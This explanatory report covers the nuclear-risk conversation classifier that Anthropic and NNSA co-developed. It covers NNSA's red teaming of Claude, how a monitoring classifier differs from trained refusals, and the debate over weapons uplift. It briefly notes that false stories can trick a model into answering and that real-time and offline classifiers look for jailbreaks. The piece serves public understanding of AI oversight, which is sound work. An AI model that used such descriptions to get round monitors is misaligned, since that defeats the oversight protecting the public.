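# The nuclear-risk conversation classifier built by Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration

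## What the nuclear classifier is and who built it

The nuclear classifier is an AI system that labels nuclear-related conversations between users and Claude, the family of AI models developed by the US company Anthropic. It labels a conversation "concerning" if it may be an attempt to get help with a nuclear weapon, and "benign" if it is ordinary talk of nuclear energy, medicine, policy, history or news. Anthropic announced the system on 21 August 2025 as joint work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy (DOE) responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, and with DOE's national laboratories. The company reported 96% accuracy in preliminary testing and wrote that the classifier was already running on people's conversations with Claude.

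Anthropic qualified that last point in a longer companion post, which described the classifier as an "experimental addition" to its safeguards that monitored "a percentage of Claude traffic". It did not give the percentage. Most of what the public knows about the system comes from these two posts. Neither quotes an NNSA official, and Anthropic did not publish the classifier or the government's list of warning signs behind it. Press reports from the same days add some details, mostly from the company, and conflict with its own account in one or two places.

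### The parties

Anthropic is a San Francisco company, founded in 2021, that describes its business as AI safety and research (Exchange Monitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2025). Claude, its large language model, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to what users type. Anthropic's role in the nuclear work comes from running Claude and holding users' conversations with it.

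Congress established NNSA in 2000 as a semi-autonomous agency within DOE, according to NNSA's *Missions* page, but the agency traces its roots to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. NNSA's *The National Nuclear Security Administration at a Glance* (2024) puts its workforce at more than 65,000 federal and contract employees. Most of them do work such as maintaining warheads and supplying reactors for the Navy's ships. The agency also works to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, which it defines to include preventing the spread of the "materials or knowledge needed to create them". The knowledge part of that definition covers a system that answers technical questions for anyone with an account.

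DOE has since given NNSA a formal role in AI. According to the Department of Energy's *AI* page, NNSA leads the US government's safety testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, for nuclear and radiological risk. NNSA's office for counterterrorism and counterproliferation probably did the Claude work. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, identifies it as the office that studies AI and the nuclear threat through red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system do what it should not. Its head, Wendin Smith, also spoke for NNSA when the Claude tests first became public in 2024. Neither fact proves that her staff did the testing, and Anthropic wrote only of "NNSA staff".

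Anthropic did not name the laboratories that took part in the project or say what they contributed. The Department of Energy counts 17 national laboratories, three of which belong to NNSA and are managed by private contractors. NNSA's *Locations* page describes Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore, in California, as design laboratories responsible for the nuclear explosives package in US weapons. Sandia, with its main sites in the same two states, develops the non-nuclear components and does the systems engineering. These three are the obvious candidates for a project about weapons knowledge, but others could have taken part. The Department of Energy's *Office of Science Laboratories* page lists NNSA among the agencies served by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which is not one of the three.

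Anthropic says it "co-developed" the classifier with NNSA. According to its longer post, NNSA wrote the list of warning signs, which Anthropic calls nuclear risk indicators, and Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams turned the list into a working classifier. NNSA then checked test results and sent back comments. Anthropic runs the classifier.

### Why the subject is difficult

Nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge serves peaceful and military ends. Power reactors and fission bombs both get their energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei, and hospitals depend on radioactive materials made in reactors. Even NNSA's own Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the country's only source of enriched uranium components for weapons, provides enriched uranium for the Navy. Searching conversations for the word "uranium" would therefore mostly find conversations with engineers, medical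 students, historians and submariners, and very few with people who wanted a bomb.

Improving on a word search requires knowing which questions matter. The people who know work for NNSA and its laboratories, and secrecy law limits what they can tell a private company. Work based on publicly available material can also raise secrecy problems. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), describes how John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information, after which the government classified his work. A language model trained on a great deal of public text raises a similar worry, because facts that may be harmless separately could become dangerous when selected and combined.

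Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so it could not hand a batch of their conversations to a weapons agency for review. According to the company, sharing information was a harder problem than the engineering, because NNSA had to keep some of what it knew to look for classified and Anthropic had to keep the conversations private. Much of the design follows from these two restrictions, including the decision to test the classifier on invented conversations.

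### What a classifier does

A classifier sorts things into categories. Anthropic compares its own to an email spam filter, which is a reasonable starting point. A spam filter estimates whether a message resembles junk and labels it, and other software or a person then decides what to do with the message. The filter does not write or answer email. It can miss junk or flag a genuine message, and the nuclear classifier can make the same two kinds of error.

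Junk mail is plentiful, and users correct a spam filter whenever they move a message out of the wrong folder. By contrast, conversations in which someone really seeks a nuclear weapon are rare by Anthropic's own account, so the company had few natural examples to work from, and a person whose conversation is mislabeled may never find out.

The classifier is meant to separate benign conversations from concerning ones. It should label a conversation benign if a student in a nuclear engineering course asks Claude how operators keep a reactor's output steady, and concerning if a user asks for help designing a weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* drew the same contrast between a scientist with questions about reactors and a spy after weapons secrets. A crude filter would get most such pairs right, so any advantage the classifier has would come from the conversations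 in between, such as one in which a student's essay on the Manhattan Project becomes steadily more technical.

The classifier is a separate system from Claude. Developers can also train Claude itself to refuse certain requests, in which case the same model makes the judgement and writes the reply. The classifier only labels conversations, and a label by itself doesn't change what Claude writes. The developer decides whether to stop the reply, send the conversation for review, or close the account.

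Neither announcement explains why Anthropic wanted a nuclear classifier in addition to Claude's refusals, beyond a remark that several safety tools together give a more precise result, but the general reasons can be inferred. If a user gets Claude to answer by telling it a false story, the classifier may still flag the conversation. A refusal stops only one reply and may not alert Anthropic's staff to a conversation they should review, as a classifier label can. If NNSA revises its list, Anthropic can change the classifier without retraining Claude.

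A wrong refusal leaves a student without an answer, whereas a wrong flag from a monitoring classifier takes up a reviewer's time and intrudes on the student's privacy, though the student still gets the answer and probably notices nothing. This gives a developer some reason to keep refusals fairly narrow and let the classifier flag more broadly, but Anthropic has not said that it set up the nuclear system this way. Monitoring cannot take back an answer the model has already given. A classifier that covers only a share of traffic also misses the rest, while the model's training applies to every conversation.

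Reports differ on whether the nuclear classifier only monitors conversations or can also stop them. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025), published on the day of the announcement, described a tool that can "block" concerning conversations, such as those about building nuclear reactors. The example is almost certainly a mistake, since Anthropic treats discussion of nuclear energy as benign. It is less clear whether the tool can block conversations. Anthropic wrote that the classifier could identify concerning queries "in real-time", which would be fast enough to interrupt a reply, but it described using the classifier only for monitoring.

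Anthropic uses classifiers elsewhere both to block and to monitor. In a plan for its broader safeguards, it lists real-time classifiers that block "uses of concern" and more powerful offline ones that look for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model out of its restrictions. Under the same plan, some users can access models without those classifiers, which is possible because the classifiers are separate from the model. On the published evidence, the nuclear classifier is best understood as a monitor. Anthropic may have connected it to something stronger since, but it has not announced that.

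### From government tests to live use

The classifier grew out of testing by the NNSA, whose staff spent about a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment, at first to find out whether the models posed a risk at all. Drawing on that experience, the agency compiled the risk indicators and wrote them at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see them. Through the indicators, the agency shared a much reduced form of its knowledge with the company.

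Anthropic built the classifier from the indicators and then tested it on synthetic prompts. NNSA provided some example prompts, which Anthropic used to generate a larger set containing both deliberately concerning and benign prompts. The set had more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels against the expected answers. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response and repeated the test. The 96% figure comes from this synthetic test, not from real users' conversations.

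Anthropic then deployed the classifier on a share of real Claude conversations. NNSA validated the results on synthetic data, but only Anthropic has publicly said that the classifier "works well" on real traffic. As of August 2025, Anthropic said it planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of leading AI developers, so that other companies could build similar safeguards with NNSA.

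### Timeline, 2024 to 2026

- **April 2024.** NNSA begins red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models of that year.
- **October 2024.** President Biden issues a national security memorandum that calls on DOE and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.
- **14 November 2024.** The work becomes public in Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), which describes a pilot programme due to run through February 2025 and to take in the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic does not disclose the findings.
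- **Around spring 2025.** Anthropic and NNSA start on the classifier. The date is an inference from Anthropic's statement that joint development began after a year of red teaming.
- **21 August 2025.** Anthropic announces the classifier, by then already in use on some Claude traffic.
- **27 February 2026.** President Trump directs federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after a dispute between the company and the Defense Department over limits on military use, as Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, recount. The Defense Secretary announces that he will have the company designated a supply-chain risk.
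- **March 2026.** The government makes that designation under two separate statutes.
- **June 2026.** The Commerce Department reportedly places export controls on two newer Claude models on 12 June. The controls end on 30 June.
- **August 2026.** A federal judge in Northern California finds one designation to be "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported on 28 August.
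- **Late September 2026.** A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation, a defeat that Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, reported on 25 September.
- **13 November 2026.** Anthropic has challenged the appeals court's ruling, according to the law firm's note Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and the designation remains in force.

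## What NNSA tested in Claude, and whether a chatbot could help build a weapon

NNSA began testing Claude in April 2024, sixteen months before Anthropic announced the classifier. Anthropic wrote in February 2025 that it was the first frontier AI company to work with NNSA and the national laboratories to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment, a computer system cleared to hold some of the government's most closely guarded information. The company said the aim was to learn how large language models might add to nuclear risks to national security or help address them.

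Some accounts date the start of a formal partnership between Anthropic and NNSA to February 2024. February probably marks an agreement and April the first tests. April is the safer date for the testing. Axios reported it in November 2024, while the pilot was still running, and Anthropic has used it in two later posts. In one of them, though, Anthropic wrote that it had "partnered" with NNSA in April, which makes it less clear that the agreement and the tests were separate events. All of these dates seem to come from Anthropic.

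NNSA first tested Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle of the three model sizes Anthropic offered at the time. It was not Anthropic's most capable model even in 2024, so NNSA would learn little about later models from what it could do. Axios reported that Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, to prepare Claude for government use. The pilot was to end with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic has not published a list of the models NNSA tested after the pilot.

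The choice of a Top Secret system was probably meant to protect the questions as much as the answers. A weapons specialist may reveal which details matter by typing a well-aimed question into a commercial chatbot, or by telling a company whether an answer is right. When the testing happens on a government system, the questions and the specialists' judgments stay on that system, but this also limits what Anthropic's staff can learn about how their model performed.

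The laboratories were also trying Claude as a tool for their own work. In February 2025, Anthropic announced that scientists from several of them would give Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model, real research problems from their fields at the Department of Energy's 1,000 Scientist AI Jam. The event was separate from the red teaming, which tested whether Claude could help someone get a bomb, but the two purposes are easy to confuse. Axios, for instance, described the NNSA partnership in August 2025 as a search for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments.

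### What NNSA looked for

According to Axios, NNSA was testing whether people could use Anthropic's models for harmful nuclear purposes, such as developing weapons. Wendin Smith of NNSA described the task more broadly, as testing AI's "ability to generate outputs that could potentially represent nuclear or radiological risks".

Smith's statement covers radiological as well as nuclear risks. A radiological device, or dirty bomb, uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material and produces no nuclear explosion. Hospitals and industry around the world use radioactive sources, so the material is much less scarce than the material for a nuclear weapon. Anthropic described its classifier only in terms of nuclear weapons and has not said whether it also covers dirty bombs.

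Smith's wording is close to an instruction President Biden had given the month before. His *Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) told the Department of Energy, acting mainly through NNSA, to seek within 120 days a way to run rapid, systematic tests of AI models' capacity "to generate or exacerbate nuclear and radiological risks". NNSA was to coordinate closely with the National Security Agency and the AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI. The 120 days ended in late February 2025, about when the Claude pilot was due to end. NNSA probably used the pilot to work out how to test language models, since nobody had an established method.

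The partnership survived the change of administration and was still active in August 2025, when Anthropic wrote that it was continuing to work with NNSA on evaluations. Axios had doubted in November 2024 that safety-testing partnerships of this kind would last.

Anthropic withheld the pilot's findings because of their sensitivity, but told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. NNSA hasn't publicly described any results either. Outsiders therefore don't know whether Claude ever gave an answer that worried the testers, how many questions they asked, or what they compared the answers with. Without a comparison, a red-teaming exercise doesn't provide evidence about uplift, the help that a model gives beyond what a person could get from other sources. An accurate answer about nuclear physics may give no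 uplift if a student could find it in a university library in an afternoon.

### What Anthropic's system cards disclose

A developer usually publishes a system card with a new model to explain how it tested the model and why it considered it safe to release. Anthropic's cards group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under the heading CBRN. Almost all the tests behind that heading are biological, though it can give the impression that the company has published nuclear findings.

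Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 bases its section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks on threat models, or accounts of who might do harm and how, that concern biological risks. The tests include virology tasks, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, and trials of whether the model helps people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Because of these tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave dangerous help, and it released the model under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to a model's abilities. As far as the published list of tests shows, no nuclear test contributed to that decision.

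Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) has a section on radiological and nuclear risks on page 120. The section fills less than a page, since the contents list puts the headings before and after it on the same page. The biological evaluations run for about twelve pages. Anthropic says in its 2025 cards that it runs no nuclear evaluations itself, that NNSA does the testing and shares only high-level measures and guidance with the company, and that the company does not publish the results.

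The overall verdict in the Opus 4.5 card has the same limitation. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross its "CBRN-4" threshold, which it said would mean raising a second-tier state's bioweapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. That definition does not mention nuclear weapons, so the verdict does not cover them. Anthropic also said the verdict was less clear than it would have liked. It wrote that it had a limited understanding of the people who might pose a threat and the abilities they would need, partly because it lacked access to restricted information. That difficulty must be greater in the nuclear field, where the law keeps more of the relevant knowledge secret.

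Anthropic's 2026 system cards add little. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, still lists a conclusion on all four CBRN risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from 28 May, opens with a summary of the evaluations under the Responsible Scaling Policy. The summary names chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and misalignment (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend), but not nuclear or radiological risks. Anthropic had always left the testing to NNSA, so it may treat those risks elsewhere, and their absence from a summary is weak evidence that the testing stopped.

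Anthropic seems to have wanted more radiological expertise of its own. In March 2026 it advertised for a weapons expert with at least five years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives and knowledge of radiological dispersal devices, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax's *Anthropic caută un expert în arme pentru a opri „utilizarea abuzivă catastrofală” a programului lor* (2026), which drew on a BBC story. The company told the BBC that the post was similar to others it had created in sensitive areas. Some experts were uneasy because the approach gives AI tools information about weapons, even if their developers tell them not to use it.

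According to the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic runs its own dangerous-capability tests on several versions of a model, including "helpful-only" versions from which it has removed the safeguards and the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. A test of the ordinary version doesn't separate what the model knows from what it will agree to tell. Anthropic has not said which kind NNSA tested. If NNSA had only the ordinary version, harmless answers may show that Claude refused well without showing what a user could get by deceiving it.

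### Which parts of a weapons effort a chatbot could affect

A state or group that wants a nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. It also needs facilities to produce or process that material and make the other parts, people experienced in this work, and information. A chatbot provides information, so the question is how far information can make up for shortages of the other three.

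A chatbot cannot directly make up for a shortage of fissile material. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) reports on workshops that the industry body held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, where nuclear and AI experts considered how AI might help thieves and saboteurs. The Forum concluded that the main bottleneck for a malicious actor is access to high-quality nuclear material, rather than hazardous knowledge. It suggested that effort might be better spent on testing and strengthening the protection of nuclear sites than on the abilities of AI models.

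This view has considerable historical support. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and only a small share to the laboratory that designed the bombs. Libya bought weapon design documents from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but gave up its programme in 2003 without having produced the nuclear material needed to build a weapon.

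The Forum's conclusion has limits, though. Experts at the workshops pointed out that meaningfully assessing help with weapons development requires deep nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information. The Forum avoided that problem by looking at earlier steps, the theft of material and the sabotage of facilities, so it did not study the question that NNSA put to Claude. Its statement about the bottleneck is expert opinion, and the Forum called the findings preliminary. The Forum's members, including Anthropic, also stand to gain from the idea that the most important defences are physical security measures run by others.

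Information can also affect access to material indirectly. Nuclear sites rely on several independent layers of protection, with the strictest for the most sensitive material, and these layers work better when attackers don't know how they are arranged. The civilian nuclear industry has long been open with the public about safety and operations. That openness carried less risk when people had to request documents and piece them together by hand. The workshop experts thought that a capable model could gather scattered public facts about a site, help plan an attack on it, or write convincing messages to deceive its staff. They described these abilities as theoretical and not specific to nuclear sites. They thought AI might accelerate existing threats but doubted that it would create new ones.

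A conversation about guards, shift patterns and delivery schedules could be part of an attempt to steal nuclear material without containing any weapons physics. Anthropic described the classifier's indicators as signs of "nuclear weapons development", which may or may not include such conversations.

Experience is the hardest of the four needs to judge. Much skilled work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and struggle to write down, so a model trained mostly on text will have learned less of it than of textbook physics. But a model, unlike a library, can answer a beginner's questions at every step. Anthropic's biological trials give some idea of how much this might help. In an expert trial reported in the Opus 4.5 card, participants who used the model scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors than those who used earlier models, but their plans still contained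 critical errors that would have caused the plans to fail. No comparable nuclear trial is public, and the biological results don't transfer directly because materials for biological work are far easier to get.

Help with information and experience would be most useful to a government that already has fissile material and the plants to process it, but few experienced designers. Such a government has good reason not to send its questions to an American company's servers. An individual or small group is more likely to do so, but is also the least likely to have any material. The people most likely to use a public chatbot for this purpose are therefore the ones it could help least, as long as the material stays well protected. This is an inference from what each kind of actor has, and a state could also act through individuals or use stolen or openly downloadable models that no American company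 monitors.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, asked a few young physicists with recent doctorates and no background in weapons to produce a credible design for a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. The laboratory wanted to find out how far people with no experience could get with public information. The test addressed what officials then called the "Nth country problem", the question of which state would get the bomb next and how difficult that would be.

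The physicists read the open literature, chose an approach and worked out a design on paper. When they needed an experiment they could not do, they described it in writing, and laboratory specialists worked out what the result would have been and sent it back. The work ended in 1967 after about three person-years of effort. The laboratory judged the design credible. The government released a heavily censored version of the summary report in 2003.

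The Nth Country Experiment is the closest thing on record to an uplift study for nuclear weapons, and it supports opposite conclusions about chatbots. If three novices could reach a credible design using a library in the 1960s, then a lack of information was not what kept weapons scarce, and a chatbot that repeats public information adds little. But the novices were trained physicists, and the work took them years. A model that shortened that time, or let people without doctorates do the same, would give real uplift even if it used only public facts.

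The experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It tested one small team, with no better or worse resourced team for comparison, so it cannot show how much any single source of help contributed. The participants had been hired by a weapons laboratory. The specialists' answers to the imaginary experiments gave them reliable feedback that a real newcomer would have had to get by building and testing things. They did not have to obtain material or make parts, the stages that take most of a real programme's money and time. Because of the censorship, outsiders cannot check the judgement that the design was credible.

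John Aristotle Phillips's 1976 student design supports the same conclusion and has similar gaps. Princeton CITP quotes him describing himself as an average or below-average physics student, by which he meant that a reader did not have to be brilliant to use the public sources. He too produced only a paper design.

### Whether anyone has measured the uplift since

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how much a language model helps people with nuclear weapons work. OpenAI has published scores for some of its models on unclassified multiple-choice questions about nuclear and radiological subjects. Those scores measure how well a model recognises correct answers, which is very different from what a person can do with its help. Because the questions are unclassified, they also leave out the knowledge a weapons designer would most want.

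The lack of published results is partly deliberate. Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page warns that publications on AI and nuclear threats can create "information and attention hazards", meaning that the published facts could help someone do harm, or that publication could draw people to a possibility they had not thought of. The Forum therefore releases material only after experts in the field have reviewed it. Given this rule, the lack of results is weak evidence either way. A study that found serious uplift would probably stay private, and so might one that found none, since its description of the tasks could help someone trying to build a weapon.

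### Khlaaf's objection

The best-known criticism of the project comes from Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large AI companies. According to the institute's summary, she sees Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon as "both a magic trick and security theater". Her criticism appeared in Gault's (2025) WIRED report, *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*.

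She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, and Claude has presumably never been trained on nuclear secrets. Such a model will fail to give NNSA's testers sensitive weapons information however good their questions are, so its failure doesn't show whether they asked the right ones. A filter that draws on those tests is open to the same doubt, and there is no need for it if the model has no secrets to give away.

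Khlaaf's starting point is mostly sound. Anthropic's description of the training data for Claude Opus 4.5 lists public web pages up to May 2025, non-public data from third parties, material from paid contractors, data from users who agreed to share it, and data the company generated. Nothing in the list suggests classified documents, and an American company could not lawfully use them for this purpose. But Khlaaf needs the stronger claim that a model without secrets is not dangerous, and both the Nth Country Experiment and the Phillips case are evidence against it. In both, people worked from open sources and produced something the government thought worth classifying. A model that combines public facts well could do something similar without having seen any secrets.

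Her second step assumes that Claude failed NNSA's tests. That may be right, particularly for the 2024 models, and it would explain why the two sides went on from testing to building a monitor. But neither NNSA nor Anthropic has published the results, and Anthropic's account is consistent with Claude having passed or failed.

If Claude did fail, Khlaaf is right that the failure is weak evidence. A harmless answer might mean that Claude lacked the knowledge, that it had the knowledge and refused, or that the tester asked the wrong question, and the test alone cannot show which.

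The filter depends only partly on the tests. The classifier labels a conversation by its topic, which doesn't require Claude to know the answer to the user's question. NNSA's staff know from decades of weapons work which topics matter, and they could have written a good list of warning signs without testing Claude. Anthropic wrote that the red teaming "informed" the list, so the tests played some part, but it did not claim they were the only basis. A poor set of probes would therefore do limited damage to the list, and finding out whether the filter works requires testing it directly.

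The remaining objection is that the classifier may have little value. If Claude really cannot help build a weapon, catching people who ask it for help protects very little, though it might still show investigators that someone is trying. Anthropic has to weigh that benefit against the burden on ordinary users whose conversations the classifier flags by mistake, and the risk that the public takes an announcement of this kind as proof that a serious danger existed and is now under control.

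### The replies, and what would decide between them

Anthropic told Khlaaf that it builds safeguards before models have the abilities they guard against. There are good reasons for this. More than a year passed between the first NNSA tests and a working classifier, and a company that waited for clear evidence of danger would have to run the dangerous model without a monitor while it built one. Anthropic's experience in biology also suggests that the evidence will not be clear-cut. It wrote in the Opus 4.5 card that clearly ruling out the next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible.

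The reply answers the criticism that the filter is useless today. It is a weaker answer to the criticism that the probes are untested, because NNSA drew up its list while testing weaker models and might have left out kinds of help that only a stronger one could give. The reply is also very hard to disprove, because unless a company first describes the ability it expects and the harm that would follow, it can say that almost any safeguard will be needed later.

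Oliver Stephenson, an AI specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, is between the two. He thinks the risk is worth taking seriously because so little is known about the models of a few years from now, and he wants Anthropic to set out the risk model behind its work. For nuclear weapons, a risk model would have to identify the actor, what that actor already has, what it lacks, and how Claude could supply the missing part. Anthropic has published something similar for biology, in its definition of the CBRN-4 threshold, but nothing comparable for nuclear weapons. The Frontier Model Forum was still listing shared threat models as future work in January 2026. Stephenson's request seems the most reasonable of the three positions. The other two can't be settled without a risk model, because whether Claude's help matters depends on who is asking, for example a state with a store of plutonium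 or a teenager with a laptop.

NNSA could settle Khlaaf's doubt about the probes fairly directly by putting the same questions to a model that has sensitive weapons knowledge and is trained and kept inside a classified network. If the questions drew the knowledge out, Claude's failure to produce it would be some evidence that Claude lacks it. If they did not, Khlaaf would be right about the probes. Only the government could run this test, and a serious objection is that it would create a dangerous model.

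An uplift trial would test Anthropic's claim more directly. Two groups with similar training would work on the same problems using a library and a search engine, and one group would also have a helpful-only version of Claude. Specialists with security clearances would mark the results. This would repeat the Nth Country Experiment with a comparison group, which the original lacked. If the trial used real weapons problems, the government might classify the results, as it did with Phillips's design. A public version would therefore need substitute tasks from ordinary nuclear engineering, and people would disagree about how well those tasks represent the real ones.

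The simplest evidence NNSA could publish would be a short series of ratings. For each successive Claude model, it could state whether it found no uplift, some or a great deal, and for what kind of actor, without examples. Ratings that rose as the models improved would support Anthropic's view that the safeguard was timely. If they stayed flat over several generations, the limit would seem to be either the material or knowledge that never reaches the training data, which is closer to Khlaaf's view. The ratings would reveal very little, though a would-be proliferator could learn from even a bare "some" that the model was worth trying.

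## The list of risk indicators and how it could be given to a private company

NNSA gave Anthropic one product of its testing, the list of nuclear risk indicators used to build the classifier, but has published no ratings of Claude. Marina Favaro, who leads Anthropic's national security policy work, told WIRED that the list, which Anthropic calls a "carefully curated set", consists of topics and technical details that suggest a conversation is becoming harmful.

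Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published any of the list's entries, the number of entries, or the document's date. Outsiders also don't know whether NNSA sent the list once or revises it. Anthropic's announcement describes the list as "curated", which may mean that NNSA chose the entries from a larger set. That would be consistent with NNSA knowing more than it could share, but a single word is weak evidence.

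Anthropic wrote that NNSA developed the list "at a classification level such that it could be shared" with the company. Favaro called the list controlled but not classified, which means that engineers without security clearances could work with it. Her description clears up an ambiguity in Anthropic's wording. The classification levels under Department of Energy rules are Top Secret, Secret and Confidential, so on a strict reading Anthropic's phrase could refer to a secret list open only to employees with clearances.

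### Why nuclear information is secret from the start

Most American government secrets are secret because an official decided, under an executive order, that releasing them would harm national security. Nuclear weapons information is secret by law, without any such decision. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept the Manhattan Project's "comprehensive, rigid controls" on information, according to *Security Classification of Information*, and named the protected information Restricted Data.

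The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), which contains the Department of Energy's rules on the subject, defines Restricted Data as all data concerning one of three things:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

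The only exceptions are data that the government has declassified or formally moved out of the category. Anything else that fits the definition is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, which lawyers call being "born secret". A weapon design that a student works out at home is covered just as one from Los Alamos is.

Read literally, the definition would make much of an ordinary university course on reactors secret. In practice the department has declassified a great deal. Under its rules, officials should presume that some subjects are open, including basic science, medicine, civilian power reactors (except for uranium enrichment technology), the general effects of nuclear weapons, and general descriptions of how plants make nuclear material. They presume that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are secret, along with the details of critical steps in producing the material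 and the weaknesses of American weapons. New information in the field is born secret, meaning it counts as Restricted Data until the head of the department's Office of Classification decides otherwise. However, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify what a private person or company has produced on its own, and must do so in writing.

The line that Anthropic wanted between benign and concerning conversations is therefore close to one that the department drew long ago, and NNSA already had a basis for separating questions about power stations from questions about bombs. But the department's rules sort information, and the classifier sorts conversations. Someone with a bad purpose may ask only about open subjects, and a historian may innocently ask about a secret one. The indicators would have to take some account of what a person seems to want, which the rules on Restricted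 Data have no reason to do.

A list of indicators raises a further problem because the full set could show a reader which public facts belong together, even if each entry is harmless alone. The government made a similar argument in 1979, when it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had used public documents and interviews. As Princeton CITP recounts, the government conceded that the science was publicly available but argued that "the danger lies in the exposition of certain concepts" that nobody had disclosed together before. The judge temporarily barred publication, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the argument.

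Under Department of Energy rules, people with access to Restricted Data must submit anything that may contain it to a reviewer authorized to judge whether it is classified. NNSA's list of warning signs for nuclear weapons work, written by people who know classified information, would plainly require such a review. It is reasonable to infer that the list was reviewed and that the reviewer found nothing in it that had to stay classified, but neither NNSA nor Anthropic has described the process.

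### What "controlled" may mean

The US government uses the general term "controlled unclassified information" for unclassified material that law or policy still protects, and Favaro's phrase probably refers to information of this kind. Several legal categories could apply to the list.

The list best fits the category of unclassified controlled nuclear information, or UCNI. Section 148 of the Atomic Energy Act prohibits the unauthorised spread of certain unclassified government information, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) describes as "certain design and security information" about nuclear facilities, materials and weapons. The regulations provide for civil and criminal penalties. According to a U.S. Department of Energy leaflet, anyone who emails such a document must encrypt it, and only an authorised individual may carry it by hand. If the list is UCNI, Anthropic would have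 to control which employees open it and how they store it, but those employees wouldn't need security clearances.

Another candidate is export-controlled nuclear technology under Part 810 of the department's regulations, which NNSA administers. Part 810 restricts the transfer of unclassified nuclear technology to foreign countries and their nationals. It can apply to a conversation with a foreign colleague in an American office, so it would matter to an AI company with an international staff. But Part 810 mainly concerns reactors and the production of nuclear material, and it exempts information that is already public, so it would probably cover only some of the entries in a list about weapons.

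The department also has classification guides, which set out whether specific information is classified. Agencies must safeguard even the guides that contain no secrets and give them only to people with a need to know, presumably because a reader can learn from a guide what the government most wants to protect. A reader could learn the same from an indicator list, so the guides are the nearest existing model for it, even if NNSA used a different label.

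The list's marking has not been published. The marking would determine whether an employee who leaked the list would be committing an offence or only breaking an agreement with the employer, and it would affect how easily NNSA could give the list to other companies. A Freedom of Information Act request might reveal it, since an agency that withholds a document has to name the legal ground for doing so.

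### Specific lists and vague lists

The list had to be specific enough to be useful but vague enough that the government could release it from its secure systems. An invented example about a school exam shows why these aims conflict.

Suppose an examination board learns that a stolen answer sheet for its history exam is circulating, and that the sheet gives the wrong year for a treaty in question four. The board wants its invigilators, the people who watch the candidates, to catch anyone who has used it. It could tell them to look for candidates who seem nervous or glance around the room. This instruction is safe to hand out, because anyone who finds a copy of it learns nothing about the exam, but it would also make the invigilators suspect many honest students who are worried about failing.

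The board could instead tell the invigilators to set aside any script that gives that wrong year, which would catch nearly everyone who had copied the answer and very few others. But an invigilator who reads the instruction before the exam learns what question four is about and that one circulating answer is wrong. If a candidate gets hold of the instruction, the board has leaked part of the exam.

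The details that would make a list of nuclear indicators useful would also make it dangerous to share. NNSA's specialists presumably know which details separate a serious question from an idle one. Given those details, the classifier could pass over a physics student and flag the rare user who had found something important. Anyone who read the list would also learn which details were important. A vague list would reveal little beyond the fact that weapons are a sensitive subject, but the classifier may then flag the student too.

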